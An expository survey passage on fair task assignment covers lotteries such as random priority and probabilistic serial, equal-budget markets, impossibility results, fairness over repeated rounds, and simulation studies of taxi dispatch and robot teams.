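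Other envy-free prices can reward lying. Suppose the planner uses the balanced prices that are best for C, under which A pays 5/3. If A reports 8 instead of 10 for task 1, it still gets task 1 but pays only 1/3. Here the planner has to choose between ensuring that no agent gains by lying and doing the most for the worst-off agent.

The payments that encourage honest reporting also leave the planner with 5 units of money that it can't simply hand back. If it returned the money in equal shares, C could gain by reporting 5.9 for task 2. The assignment would stay the same, but B's payment would rise to 4.9, increasing C's share of the refund by 0.3. Hylland and Zeckhauser find the same problem in a similar scheme for public goods, where the planner must waste the proceeds to preserve the incentives.

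### Random priority

Where payments are unacceptable, planners often turn to lotteries. The simplest is random priority, also known as random serial dictatorship. The planner puts the agents in a random order, and each in turn takes its favourite among the remaining tasks. In the running example, A ranks the tasks 1, 2, 3, and B and C rank them 2, 1, 3. The six orders are equally likely:

| Order | Assignment | Values of A, B, C |
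|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A1 B2 C3 | 10, 9, 1 |
| A, C, B | A1 B3 C2 | 10, 4, 5 |
| B, A, C | A1 B2 C3 | 10, 9, 1 |
| B, C, A | A3 B2 C1 | 5, 9, 2 |
| C, A, B | A1 B3 C2 | 10, 4, 5 |
| C, B, A | A3 B1 C2 | 5, 5, 5 |

The expected values are 8.33 for A, 6.67 for B and 3.17 for C. Their total, 18.17, is about 9 percent below the highest possible total. Random priority is strategy-proof because an agent's report can't affect which tasks remain when its turn comes, so the agent can do no better than take its favourite of those tasks. Every assignment random priority produces is also Pareto efficient.

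An agent can envy another before the draw, even though all agents have the same chance of each place in the order. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wikipedia's article on the method once said this could not happen. In an example with three agents, P likes task 1 best and task 2 almost as much, Q likes task 2 best and task 1 almost as much, and R likes task 1 best and task 3 almost as much. Each considers its remaining task worthless. P gets one of the two tasks it likes in four of the six orders. Q gets task 2 in five of them, because R never competes for it, so P would rather have Q's lottery than its own.

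This envy is limited, as P values Q's lottery at no more than twice its own. To show this, we can pair each order in which P precedes Q with the order in which they switch places. When P chooses before Q, it values its own task at least as much as Q's. After the switch, Q chooses from the tasks P could have had, so P values Q's new task no more than the task P picked before the switch. Connor and colleagues lower the limit to √2, or about 1.41, and no smaller limit holds for all tables.

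### Probabilistic serial

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed a lottery called probabilistic serial. It treats each task as a cake of size 1. All agents eat at the same speed, each from its favourite unfinished cake, until each has eaten a total of 1. The fraction of a cake that an agent eats is its chance of getting that task.

In the running example, A starts on task 1 while B and C share task 2. At time 1/2, task 2 is gone and half of task 1 remains. All three now eat task 1 and finish it at time 2/3. A has eaten 2/3 of it, and B and C have each eaten 1/6. All three spend the last third of the time on task 3. These shares give the same chances as random priority, so the expected values are the same.

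The planner can't draw separately for each agent, because two agents might win the same task. Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that a joint draw with the right chances exists, and Hylland and Zeckhauser give a way to carry it out. In this example, B and C each have a 1/2 chance of task 2 and a 1/3 chance of task 3. The planner can toss a coin to decide whether to shift a 1/3 chance of task 2 from C to B and a 1/3 chance of task 3 from B to C, or do the reverse. Either way, every row and column still adds up to 1 and at least one entry becomes zero. Averaged over the two outcomes, the chances stay the same. Repeating such steps eventually assigns each agent exactly one task.

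Random priority and probabilistic serial can produce different lotteries with four agents. Suppose P and Q rank the tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, while R and S rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. Under random priority, P has a 1/12 chance of task 2, which it gets when Q chooses first and P second. R likewise has a 1/12 chance of task 1. Both would gain by trading these chances. Probabilistic serial avoids this waste because P and Q split the probability of getting task 1, while R and S split that of task 2. Each agent therefore has a 1/2 chance of its first choice, compared with 5/12 under random priority.

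Probabilistic serial is ordinally efficient, which means no other lottery gives every agent at least as good a chance of getting its first choice, one of its first two, and so on, while giving some agent a better chance. It is also envy-free before the draw, because each agent always eats the task it ranks highest among those still available.

However, the rule isn't strategy-proof. Suppose P and Q rank three tasks 1, 2, 3, R ranks them 2, 3, 1, and P's values are (10, 9, 0). If P is honest, it gets task 1 with probability 1/2 and task 2 with probability 1/6, for an expected value of 6.5. If it pretends to prefer task 2, it gets task 2 with probability 1/2 and task 1 with probability 1/4, for an expected value of 7. The lie halves P's chance of getting its first choice, so it helps only because P values its second choice nearly as much. Aziz and Brandl (2022) describe the rule as weakly strategy-proof,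 meaning that no lie raises an agent's expected value under every set of values that fits its ranking. According to *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, lying can multiply an agent's expected value by at most 1.5, and an agent has no reason to lie when there are enough copies of each task.

### The equal-budget market

Both lotteries use only rankings, which can leave everyone worse off. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example in which three people value three jobs at (100, 10, 0), (100, 10, 0) and (100, 80, 0). Their rankings are identical, so random priority and probabilistic serial give each person a one-third chance of each job. Their expected values are 36.7, 36.7 and 60. If the third person took the second job and the other two tossed a coin for the first, these would rise to 50, 50 and 80.

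To find such improvements, Hylland and Zeckhauser simulate a market. Each agent gets a budget of 1 in artificial money, which it can spend only on chances of getting tasks. If a task's price is 2, a 50 percent chance of getting it costs 1. Each agent's chances must add up to 1. Within its budget, the agent buys the set of chances with the highest expected value, choosing the cheapest if several tie. The planner looks for prices at which the chances sold of each task also add up to 1. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist.

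In the running example, prices of 1, 2 and 0 for tasks 1, 2 and 3 clear the market. A spends its budget on task 1 and gets it for certain. B and C each buy a half chance of task 2 and get a half chance of task 3, which is free. The expected values for A, B and C are 10, 6.5 and 3, for a total of 19.5. Compared with the other lotteries, A gains 1.67 and B and C each lose 0.17.

The result is efficient by expected values, a stronger condition than ordinal efficiency. It is also envy-free before the draw, since every agent could have bought any other agent's chances. The agents' scales don't need a common unit or zero, because stretching or shifting an agent's row doesn't change what the agent buys.

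Hylland and Zeckhauser also connect the market to the utilitarian rule. For any result of the market, the agents' rows can be weighted so that every assignment in the draw has the highest weighted total. In the running example, the draw is between A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2, which tie when we multiply C's row by 1.25. But the weights depend on the reports. If the planner fixed the weights in advance and ran the assignment algorithm, agents would again have strong reasons to lie.

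Agents can sometimes manipulate the market too. If three agents value three tasks at (100, 90, 0), (100, 60, 0) and (100, 10, 0), the second agent can raise its expected value from 53.3 to 55.0 by reporting a value of about 77 instead of 60 for the second task. This raises the price of the second task and lowers the price of the first. In a similar example with 81 agents and 27 places in each task, the corresponding agent can only lose by lying. Aziz and Brown (2020) show in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* that if each agent has only two values, such as one for good tasks and one for bad, not even a group can gain by lying.

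Computing the prices is also PPAD-hard, according to *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, so a fast algorithm for all cases is unlikely. The Eisenberg–Gale program is easier to solve and keeps the efficiency, but an agent may value another's lottery up to twice as much as its own.

### Limits on what lotteries can achieve

The three lotteries have these properties:

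| | Random priority | Probabilistic serial | Equal-budget market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficient after the draw | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinally efficient | no | yes | yes |
| Efficient by expected values | no | no | yes |
| Envy-free before the draw | no | yes | yes |
| Strategy-proof | yes | no | no |

No lottery can have every property in the table. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more agents, no rule without payments is strategy-proof, efficient by expected values and symmetric (agents with the same values get the same expected value). Any two of these properties are possible together. Letting agents choose in a fixed order lacks symmetry, random priority lacks efficiency, and the equal-budget market lacks strategy-proofness.

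Weakening the efficiency requirement helps only a little. *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* reports Bogomolnaia and Moulin's proof that ordinal efficiency is also incompatible with strategy-proofness and equal treatment of agents with the same ranking. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) adds that a strategy-proof lottery can't be both envy-free and Pareto efficient after the draw. A planner who insists on honest reporting and efficient final assignments must therefore accept some envy, as under random priority.

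### The cost in total preference

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that, with normalised rows, random priority for n agents always achieves at least a fraction of order 1/√n of the highest total. The guaranteed fraction therefore roughly halves when the number of agents quadruples. No strategy-proof rule can guarantee a fraction of a better order, even if it uses the values agents report as well as their rankings.

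To see why random priority achieves this, suppose every value is close to 0 or 1 and the best assignment gives k agents a task worth about 1. The first agent to choose always gets about 1, which is enough if k is at most √n. If k is larger, each choice rules out at most two of these k agents, the one choosing and the one whose task it takes. After l choices, at least k − 2l of the n − l agents waiting still have their good task available, so the next agent to choose is one of them with a chance of at least (k − 2l)/(n − l). Adding up these chances gives an expected total of at least about k²/4n. This is a share of k/4n of the best total, which exceeds 1/(4√n) when k is above √n.

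The proof that no strategy-proof rule does much better uses agents who would gain by imitating others. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are specialists. Each specialist values a different task at 1 and the other specialists' tasks between 0.01 and 0.02. The other 9,900 agents all value the first specialist's task at 1 and the other 99 specialists' tasks between 0.01 and 0.02. The remaining tasks are nearly worthless to everyone.

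The best total is about 100, with every specialist in its own task. A rule that treats the ordinary agents alike can give each an expected value of only about 0.0004, because there are so many of them. If an ordinary agent imitated a specialist, it would get that specialist's task with the same probability p as the specialist, worth at least 0.01p to it. To make imitation unprofitable, p must be at most about 0.04. The specialists then seldom get their own tasks, and the expected total can't exceed about 8. Treating the agents unequally doesn't improve the worst case, because the planner could randomly shuffle them first, which would make the rule treat them alike without lowering its guarantee.

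The loss is smaller in small teams. With three agents and each row scaled to run from 0 to 1, random priority achieves at least two thirds of the best total, and 87 percent in the running example. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues raise the three-agent guarantee to 69.9 percent with a rule that uses reported values as well as rankings. The first agent in a random order reports a value α for its second choice, and gets its first choice with probability (6 − 2α³)/8 and its second with probability (1 + 3α²)/8. With these probabilities, the agent does best by reporting α truthfully.

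The bad cases are also unusual. Deng, Gao and Zhang (2017), in *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms*, point out that the worst tables for random priority combine identical rankings with values close to 0 or 1. They prove that after small random changes to any table, the highest total is on average at most a constant multiple of random priority's total, regardless of the number of agents. For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they bound the average ratio by 1 + e, about 3.72. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*, lower this bound to 2 when there are many agents.

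Even a ratio of 2 greatly overstates the typical loss. Gao and Zhang's proof compares the largest conceivable total, n, with what a random assignment would achieve, about n/2. Random priority does much better, because when k tasks remain, the next agent takes the largest of k independent numbers, which averages k/(k + 1). For a thousand agents, these averages add up to about 993.5, which is half a percent below the highest total of about 998.4.

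A rule that uses only rankings loses more when everyone dislikes the same tasks but some agents dislike them much more than others. A planner with data from earlier assignments can measure the loss by running both rules on the same tables.

### When one designer owns all the agents

When one designer owns a whole team of robots and calculates their preference numbers, the robots gain nothing by lying if their only goal is the team's total. The designer then has no reason to give up part of that total for strategy-proofness. But if each robot learns from a reward for its own task, it may learn to exaggerate as C did, even though one designer owns them all.

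Estimation errors remain even when nobody lies, and payments don't correct them. Suppose C's true value for task 2 is 5, but the designer's estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 7. An estimate of 3 leads to A1 B2 C3, with a true total of 20. An estimate of 7 leads to A1 B3 C2, with an estimated total of 21 but a true total of 19. On average, the designer expects 20.5 and gets 19.5, although the estimates are right on average. The solver is more likely to select pairs whose values the designer has overestimated, so a baseline computed from noisy estimates tends to be too high.

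A matching method can protect against errors in agents' reports without protecting against lies. Aldridge makes this distinction for a method she tests on shopping agents built from language models. She proves a form of stability under random errors, but also gives an example in which an agent raises its value from 6.04 to 6.38 by lying. Shopping agents that compete for scarce goods on behalf of different customers have an incentive to lie in this way.

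### Fairness before and after the draw

Even when honesty isn't a concern, a lottery can make an assignment fairer. In the tie described earlier, where C values task 2 at 6, the utilitarian rule allows the planner to give task 2 to B every time. A coin toss has the same expected total and gives both agents a chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind to criticise Harsanyi's argument for summing, since a sum doesn't reflect that the coin toss is fairer.

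But equal chances don't make the final assignment equal. Under random priority, C's expected value is 3.17, but C gets a value of only 1 in a third of the draws. The worst-off agent's value after the draw averages 2.83, while the assignment A3 B1 C2 guarantees everyone 5. C's expected value is useful for comparing C's prospects under different lotteries, but anyone who cares about how people actually end up needs the worst-off agent's average.

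When agents receive several items each, a planner can also limit inequality in the final allocation. *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* describes how to run the probabilistic serial lottery so that, after the draw, removing one item from an envied agent's bundle would end the envy. With one task per agent, every assignment meets this guarantee, because removing the envied agent's only task leaves nothing to envy.

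Which kind of fairness matters more depends on what happens to the agent who loses the draw. If task 3 is merely dull, a coin toss between B and C is a reasonable way to decide who does it. If task 3 leaves an agent without something it needs, a fair chance beforehand doesn't meet that need, so the planner has a stronger reason to choose A3 B1 C2.

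## Fairness when tasks are assigned again and again

A coin toss between B and C leaves one of them with task 3, but if the same tasks come back tomorrow, the loser can have a better one. Many planners assign tasks repeatedly, such as a taxi dispatcher who matches drivers with passengers every minute or so, or housemates who divide the same chores every day. Each agent then cares about its total over many rounds, and a planner may hope that maximising the agents' total preference in each round will treat everyone about equally over time.

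### When losses even out

This hope is reasonable if the preference matrix keeps changing and no agent has a lasting advantage. Suppose each round uses a large table of new random costs, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula given earlier for one agent's cost then gives a mean of 1.645/n and a standard deviation of about 1.45/n. Over 100 rounds, an agent's average cost typically differs from the common mean by about 9 percent.

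*Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019) gives a similar result for items that arrive one at a time and go to whoever values them most. If values are random and every agent is equally likely to value an item most, then after enough items there is very probably either no envy or only envy that would disappear if we removed one item from the envied agent's bundle. According to *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations* (2023), later work shows that this still approximately holds when agents' values are correlated.

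If the table stays the same, differences between agents don't even out over the rounds. *Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (Caragiannis and Narang, 2022) points out that repeating the best single assignment then gives the highest total over all rounds, because no round can do better than that assignment. In the running example, C gets task 3 every time.

A fair rule can fail in the same way if it is applied to each round separately. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which Alice values a cake at 0.2 and a donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. The utilitarian rule and the max-min rule both give Alice the donut, because Bob values the cake more than she does. After ten rounds under either rule, Alice has received a total value of 5 and Bob 3.

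### Taking turns

The planner can instead alternate between the utilitarian choice and the Nash choice:

| Plan for two rounds | Totals of A, B, C | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 twice | 20, 18, 2 | 40 |
| A1 B2 C3, then A1 B3 C2 | 20, 13, 6 | 39 |
| A1 B3 C2 twice | 20, 8, 10 | 38 |
| A3 B1 C2 twice | 10, 10, 10 | 30 |

Alternating lowers the total to 2.5 percent below the highest possible and triples what C gets. It also removes all envy, which no single assignment in this table can do without payments. B and C each do task 2 once and task 3 once, so neither envies the other. Neither envies A, because doing task 1 twice would be worth 10 to B and 4 to C, less than the 13 and 6 they get by alternating. Someone who cares only about the worst-off agent's total would still choose A3 B1 C2 twice.

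The totals depend only on how often each agent has each task. Any table of nonnegative whole numbers whose rows and columns each add up to T can be split into T assignments, by the argument behind Birkhoff's theorem. A planner can therefore choose the counts first and work out the schedule afterwards.

One natural choice is a full rotation, in which each agent does every task once in n rounds. Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, argue that this is the only schedule guaranteed to be fair after n rounds if the planner knows only that everyone ranks the tasks in the same order. From the ranking alone, the planner can't tell whether two turns at the second-best task would make up for missing the best one.

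A planner who knows the numbers can often do better than rotation. In the running example, rotating twice through A1 B2 C3, A2 B3 C1 and A3 B1 C2 takes six rounds and gives A, B and C totals of 42, 36 and 16. Alternating between A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 for six rounds gives them 60, 39 and 18, which is better for all three.

Taking turns can waste value even if every round is Pareto efficient. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) gives an example with two agents and two items, where one agent can receive both items in a round. The first agent values the items at 4 and 5, and the second values them at 3 and 9. If the first agent takes both items for two rounds and the second agent takes both for the next two, their totals are 18 and 24. Giving the first agent the first item in all four rounds and the second item in one, with the second agent getting the second item in the other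 three, would raise these totals to 21 and 27.

A rotation can also make someone wait a long time for a good task. Adams and Segal-Halevi prove that, with n agents, the planner can always arrange the rotation so that after t days every agent has had at least one of the best n/t tasks, rounded up. With twelve agents, everyone gets one of the best six tasks within two days and one of the best four within three. A stricter condition requires, for every j up to t, that each agent has had at least j of the best jn/t tasks. They found schedules that meet this condition for up to 11 agents, but none exists for 12 agents or for any number above 108.

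When tasks are assigned repeatedly, agents can receive the same total utility without getting equal turns at each task. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* gives the example of two children who ride in the same car. One always gets the better back seat, while the other alternates between the front seat and the worse back seat. Their total utility may be the same, but only the second child ever sits in front.

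### Planning many rounds ahead

Finding the best schedule for the worst-off agent is much harder than finding the best single assignment. Lim, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Fairness in Repeated Matching*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even with only two rounds and values limited to 0, 0.5 and 1. Their approximation algorithm may fall short of the best total for the worst-off agent, but the bound on this shortfall doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. They also find that a schedule that is best for the worst-off agent after every round always exists for two agents, but not always for three or more.

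Caragiannis and Narang study schedules in which removing one turn from an envied agent would end the envy. If values stay constant, one fast algorithm can find such a schedule, and another can find the schedule with the highest total value. Finding the highest-value schedule that also meets the fairness condition is NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed share of that schedule's total value.

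They also let an agent's value for a task change after the agent has done it. Maximising the total in each round may then not maximise the total over all rounds. Suppose agent 1 values tasks 2 and 3 at 0.9 each, agent 2 values task 2 at 1, and agent 3 values task 3 at 1. Each value counts only the first time the agent does the task, and all other assignments are worth 0. The best first round gives task 2 to agent 2 and task 3 to agent 3, for a total of 2. Only agent 1 can then gain anything in the second round, so the two rounds total 2.9. Suppose instead that agent 1 does task 2 and agent 3 does task 3 in the first round, then agent 1 does task 3 and agent 2 does task 2 in the second. Each round totals 1.9, so the two rounds total 3.8.

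When agents tire of a task, taking turns can give a higher total. If B's value for task 2 fell from 9 to 7 the second time, repeating A1 B2 C3 would total 38 over two rounds and alternating would total 39. If practice makes agents value a task more, repeating the same assignment is best.

### Scores that depend on past rounds

A dispatcher can't plan a whole day ahead without knowing which passengers will appear. The usual approach is to adjust the preference matrix before each round and then run the Hungarian method or another matching solver on the adjusted scores

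s_ij = p_ij + λ · g_ij.

Here g_ij depends on what the agents have received so far, and λ is the importance of fairness.

A fairness term can change the assignment only if it varies between tasks or if some agents are left idle. The simplest term would be a bonus for being behind, such as z̄ − z_i, where z_i is agent i's past total and z̄ is the average. This adds the same constant to every entry in agent i's row, which, as shown earlier, can't change the assignment if every agent gets a task. If some agents are left idle, the bonus can affect which agents get tasks.

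Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, multiply the bonus by the income r_ij that the driver would get from the request:

s_ij = p_ij + δ · (z̄ − z_i) · r_ij.

If r_ij equals p_ij, the formula multiplies each agent's row by 1 + δ(z̄ − z_i), where z_i is the agent's past income divided by the largest past income and z̄ is the mean of these scaled incomes. After one round of A1 B2 C3 in the running example, the scaled incomes are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With δ = 0.5, B's row is multiplied by 0.88 and C's by 1.28. C's points now count 1.45 times as much as B's, above the threshold of 1.25, so the Hungarian method selects A1 B3 C2 and the total incomes become 20, 13 and 6.

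Kumar and colleagues tested their method on a day of taxi requests in Manhattan with 1,000 simulated vehicles. Every request counted as 1, so the bonus didn't affect which single request a driver preferred, and it had no effect when drivers chose for themselves and conflicts were settled at random. With central matching, the bonus could give low earners priority. Of 175 combinations of settings for driver and passenger fairness, 15 served a larger share of requests and did better on all four fairness measures than a method that ignored fairness. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) gives a language model each driver's earnings and idle time, and the model favours low earners when it dispatches orders.

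Mobile networks have long used a related rule called proportional fairness. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling in Cellular Networks* (2019) describes it, a channel goes to the user with the highest ratio of current data rate to average past rate. For assignments, this means dividing each agent's row by what that agent has received so far.

In the running example, starting from A1 B2 C3, this rule gives C task 2 whenever C's total is less than 0.8 times B's. After ten rounds, A, B and C have 100, 55 and 38, for a sum of 193. Repeating the utilitarian choice would give a sum of 200 but leave C with only 10. In the long run, the rule uses A1 B2 C3 in 22.5 percent of rounds and A1 B3 C2 in the rest. These shares solve the Eisenberg–Gale program, so repetition lets agents who take only whole tasks achieve them on average. This result is expected from a theorem by Stolyar, used in *Joint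 Channel Probing and Proportional Fair Scheduling in Wireless Networks* (2010), that rules of this kind converge to the rates with the highest sum of logarithms.

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) extends the idea to any fairness measure F. Its method, GIFF, scores each pair by (1 − β) · p_ij plus β times the increase in F if agent i alone received p_ij. These increases add up exactly to the change in F when F is the sum of logarithms, but not when F is negative variance, because variance depends on all the agents at once. Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for negative variance and several other measures, the sum of the increases never overstates the true improvement, provided that payoffs are nonnegative and the predicted values are correct.

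They also tested a variant of the 2023 method that gives bonuses to low earners without penalising high ones. With a large enough weight on fairness, the variant made drivers' trip counts less equal than using no bonus. GIFF kept reducing the inequality as the weight increased.

### Learning to share

A method that considers one round at a time can still miss a good schedule. Suppose four agents share one job for 100 steps, and a new agent can take it only after a step in which nobody holds it. If one agent keeps the job, it is held for all 100 steps. If it changes hands as often as possible, it is held for only 50, but with long turns the agents can get 24 steps each, for a total of 96. Leaving the job vacant is a pure loss when judged on that step alone, so GIFF needs an extra correction that lowers an agent's score for taking a resource when giving it to others would improve fairness more.

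*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) instead trains agents to predict the long-term effects of their actions. Each agent has a learned function that scores its possible actions from local information. A central solver then chooses one action per agent to maximise the total score within the available resources. After each step, an agent receives one reward for its payoff and another for moving its accumulated payoff closer to the average. The second reward encourages low variance between agents, and a weight β balances the two.

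There are three versions. Joint optimisation learns a single function for the weighted sum. Split optimisation learns payoff and fairness separately, so the operator can change β without retraining. Fair-only optimisation adds a learned fairness function to an existing payoff model.

Kumar and Yeoh tested DECAF in five small simulations with four to ten agents. Two of them allow a direct comparison with the utilitarian policy, including the shared job just described. In the other, a decision maker gives a resource to one of five agents in each of 100 steps. It earns 0.2 for choosing the first agent, 0.4 for the second and so on up to 1 for the fifth, so the utilitarian policy always chooses the fifth.

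| | Utilitarian | Joint | Split | Fair-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job: total | 100 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Shared job: worst-off agent's payoff | 0 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| Biased decision maker: total | 100 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Biased decision maker: worst-off agent's share of the resource | 0% | 16% | 12% | 15% |

The price of fairness is about 4 percent for the shared job and around 40 percent for the biased decision maker, mostly because the problems themselves differ. Agents who share the job lose only the steps needed to hand it over, but the five agents can never earn more than 60 if they share the resource equally.

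These results come from values of β chosen to strongly favour low variance over a high total. A third simulation shows how much the settings matter. Ten agents compete for resources that make them faster, so early winners tend to keep winning. The selected joint version had a total of 140, with 3.6 for the worst-off agent, while the selected split version had a total of 108, with 8.9 for the worst-off agent.

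DECAF also combined high totals with low variance better than two earlier learning methods, FEN and SOTO. But those methods were designed for agents that act without a central solver, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them. In the shared job, FEN reached a total of 99.9 and left at least one agent with nothing, much like the utilitarian policy.

### How much of the past to count

All these methods need a rule for how long past payoffs matter. Counting every past round can be unfair to agents who arrived first. Suppose Alice has had the donut for ten rounds before Bob arrives, which puts her 5 points ahead. A max-min rule that counts every past round gives Bob the donut for the next 17 rounds, although Alice took nothing from him before he arrived. Cases like this are common in open fleets, where drivers come and go as they please, as Lujak and colleagues describe.

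Kumar and Yeoh propose past-discounting, which multiplies each agent's past total by a factor γ before adding its new payoff. With γ = 0 only the present round counts, and with γ = 1 past payoffs count in full. With γ = 0.9, Bob catches up after 7 rounds instead of 17. Discounting also helps learning algorithms. If no payoff exceeds u, a discounted total never exceeds u/(1 − γ), while a full total grows without limit and keeps producing situations the algorithm has never seen. In their experiments, agents learned fair policies with discounting but failed to do so with full memory as the time horizon grew.

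The right discount factor depends on how often the rounds occur. For a dispatcher who reassigns taxis every minute, a factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of a payoff from an hour ago to less than 0.2 percent, so a driver who earned little all morning gets almost no help in the afternoon. With 0.995, which DECAF uses for variance in four of its simulations, the weight is still 74 percent. Kumar and Yeoh support discounting with evidence that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs. This may explain why people would accept discounting, but a driver who fell behind on rent months ago may still be in debt.

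Some people take part only once, so a planner can't make up their losses later. In that case, GIFF can keep a history for groups instead of individuals. Kumar and Yeoh tested this on data about households at risk of homelessness, each of which needed one of four kinds of help. They grouped the households by each of 38 features in turn and compared the groups' average risk of becoming homeless again. For 90 percent of the features, GIFF reduced the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by 60 percent. This makes the groups' prospects more equal, but a household that gets the wrong kind of help doesn't benefit when a similar household does better later.

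## What comparisons in multi-agent systems have measured

For a small table, we can list every assignment and see exactly what we give up under each rule. Robot teams are harder to assess because the robots must also find their tasks, drive around walls and avoid one another, so researchers run simulations and report averages. What we can learn from those averages about the utilitarian rule depends on which numbers the researchers gave each rule and how they measured fairness.

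### Training on min-max assignments

In an early comparison, *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to spread out over a set of goals, one robot to each. During training, a program assigned every robot a goal at each time step and rewarded the robot for being close to it. Min-sum training used the assignment that minimized total distance, which solves the linear sum assignment problem, while min-max training used the one that minimized the longest trip. In some runs, the robots also earned a fairness reward for travelling equal distances. During the tests, the robots chose their own goals.

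The fairness measure was the mean distance travelled divided by the standard deviation. This is the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation (CV), which expresses the spread of a list of numbers as a share of their mean. The table gives the medians over 100 test runs:

| Robots | Fairness: min-sum | Fairness: min-max | Fairness: min-max with reward | Distance: min-sum | Distance: min-max | Distance: min-max with reward |
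|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 5.47 | 5.81 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 7.40 | 7.64 | 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 10.04 | 10.58 | 11.68 |

Aloor and colleagues report that min-max training with a fairness reward was on average 21 percent fairer than min-sum training but increased the distance traveled by 7 percent. The difference in distance rose with team size, from 1 percent less with three robots to 16 percent more with ten. With ten robots, adding the fairness reward to min-max training lengthened the trips by 10 percent without making them more equal.

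In crowded settings, robots trained with the fairness reward loitered near the goals to even out the distances they had travelled. If one robot has driven 2 metres and another 4, the first can make the distances equal by driving 2 unnecessary metres. A measure based only on spread counts this levelling down as an improvement.

Both kinds of training used the same distances, so the difference between them comes from the objective. However, the study compares what robots learned from the two assignments, and using the assignments directly might have given different results.

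### The DISPATCH experiments

Liu and colleagues extended this simulation to robots with different skills. A robot must reach a task and then work on it, and its preference number for the task determines how fast it works. Each task is also weighted by importance. The teams had 3, 7, 10 or 15 robots and the same number of tasks, which were placed at random among walls and obstacles.

Three centralised rules assigned the tasks. The Hungarian baseline maximised the total preference. The min-max baseline minimised the longest distance between a robot and its task. The one-to-one Eisenberg–Gale rule, a weighted Nash rule, multiplied each preference by 0.97ᵈ for a task at distance d and maximised the weighted sum of the logarithms of the results.

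Two other versions of the Eisenberg–Gale rule were decentralised or partly informed. In the learned version, robots saw only their surroundings and exchanged messages with neighbours. During training, they earned a reward for approaching the task that the centralised rule would have given them. In the online version, robots explored together with unlimited communication, and each time they had found a set number k of tasks, a program assigned these to k of the free robots.

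Liu and colleagues measured fairness by dividing each task's benefit by its weight and checking how equal the ratios were, using the inverse of the coefficient of variation (1/CV) and Jain's index. For m ratios, Jain's index is the square of their sum divided by m times the sum of their squares. It is 1 if all the ratios are equal and 1/m if one task receives all the benefit.

| Robots | Rule | Completion time | Distance | 1/CV | Jain's index |
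|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eisenberg–Gale, centralised | 2.61 | 4.03 | 3.14 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Eisenberg–Gale, learned | 2.86 | 4.42 | 3.16 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Eisenberg–Gale, online | 6.70 | 11.09 | 3.26 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Hungarian | 3.49 | 4.03 | 3.39 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Min-max | 4.13 | 4.14 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| 7 | Eisenberg–Gale, centralised | 3.03 | 10.01 | 1.91 | 0.758 |
| 7 | Eisenberg–Gale, learned | 2.75 | 10.50 | 1.91 | 0.755 |
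| 7 | Eisenberg–Gale, online | 6.53 | 21.74 | 1.92 | 0.758 |
| 7 | Hungarian | 6.65 | 10.13 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| 7 | Min-max | 7.07 | 9.92 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 10 | Eisenberg–Gale, centralised | 2.76 | 15.40 | 1.83 | 0.749 |
| 10 | Eisenberg–Gale, learned | 2.73 | 16.50 | 1.76 | 0.734 |
| 10 | Eisenberg–Gale, online | 6.79 | 28.61 | 1.84 | 0.748 |
| 10 | Hungarian | 5.51 | 15.48 | 1.35 | 0.622 |
| 10 | Min-max | 5.84 | 15.56 | 1.33 | 0.614 |
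| 15 | Eisenberg–Gale, centralised | 3.10 | 25.25 | 1.68 | 0.727 |
| 15 | Eisenberg–Gale, learned | 3.01 | 26.19 | 1.64 | 0.717 |
| 15 | Eisenberg–Gale, online | 6.90 | 46.82 | 1.63 | 0.715 |
| 15 | Hungarian | 6.14 | 24.9 | 1.20 | 0.572 |
| 15 | Min-max | 6.77 | 25.4 | 1.20 | 0.568 |

With seven or more robots, the centralised Eisenberg–Gale rule took about half as long as the Hungarian baseline and scored higher on both fairness measures, and the distances were nearly the same. The learned version was slightly faster still. The online version took much longer because the robots first had to search for the tasks.

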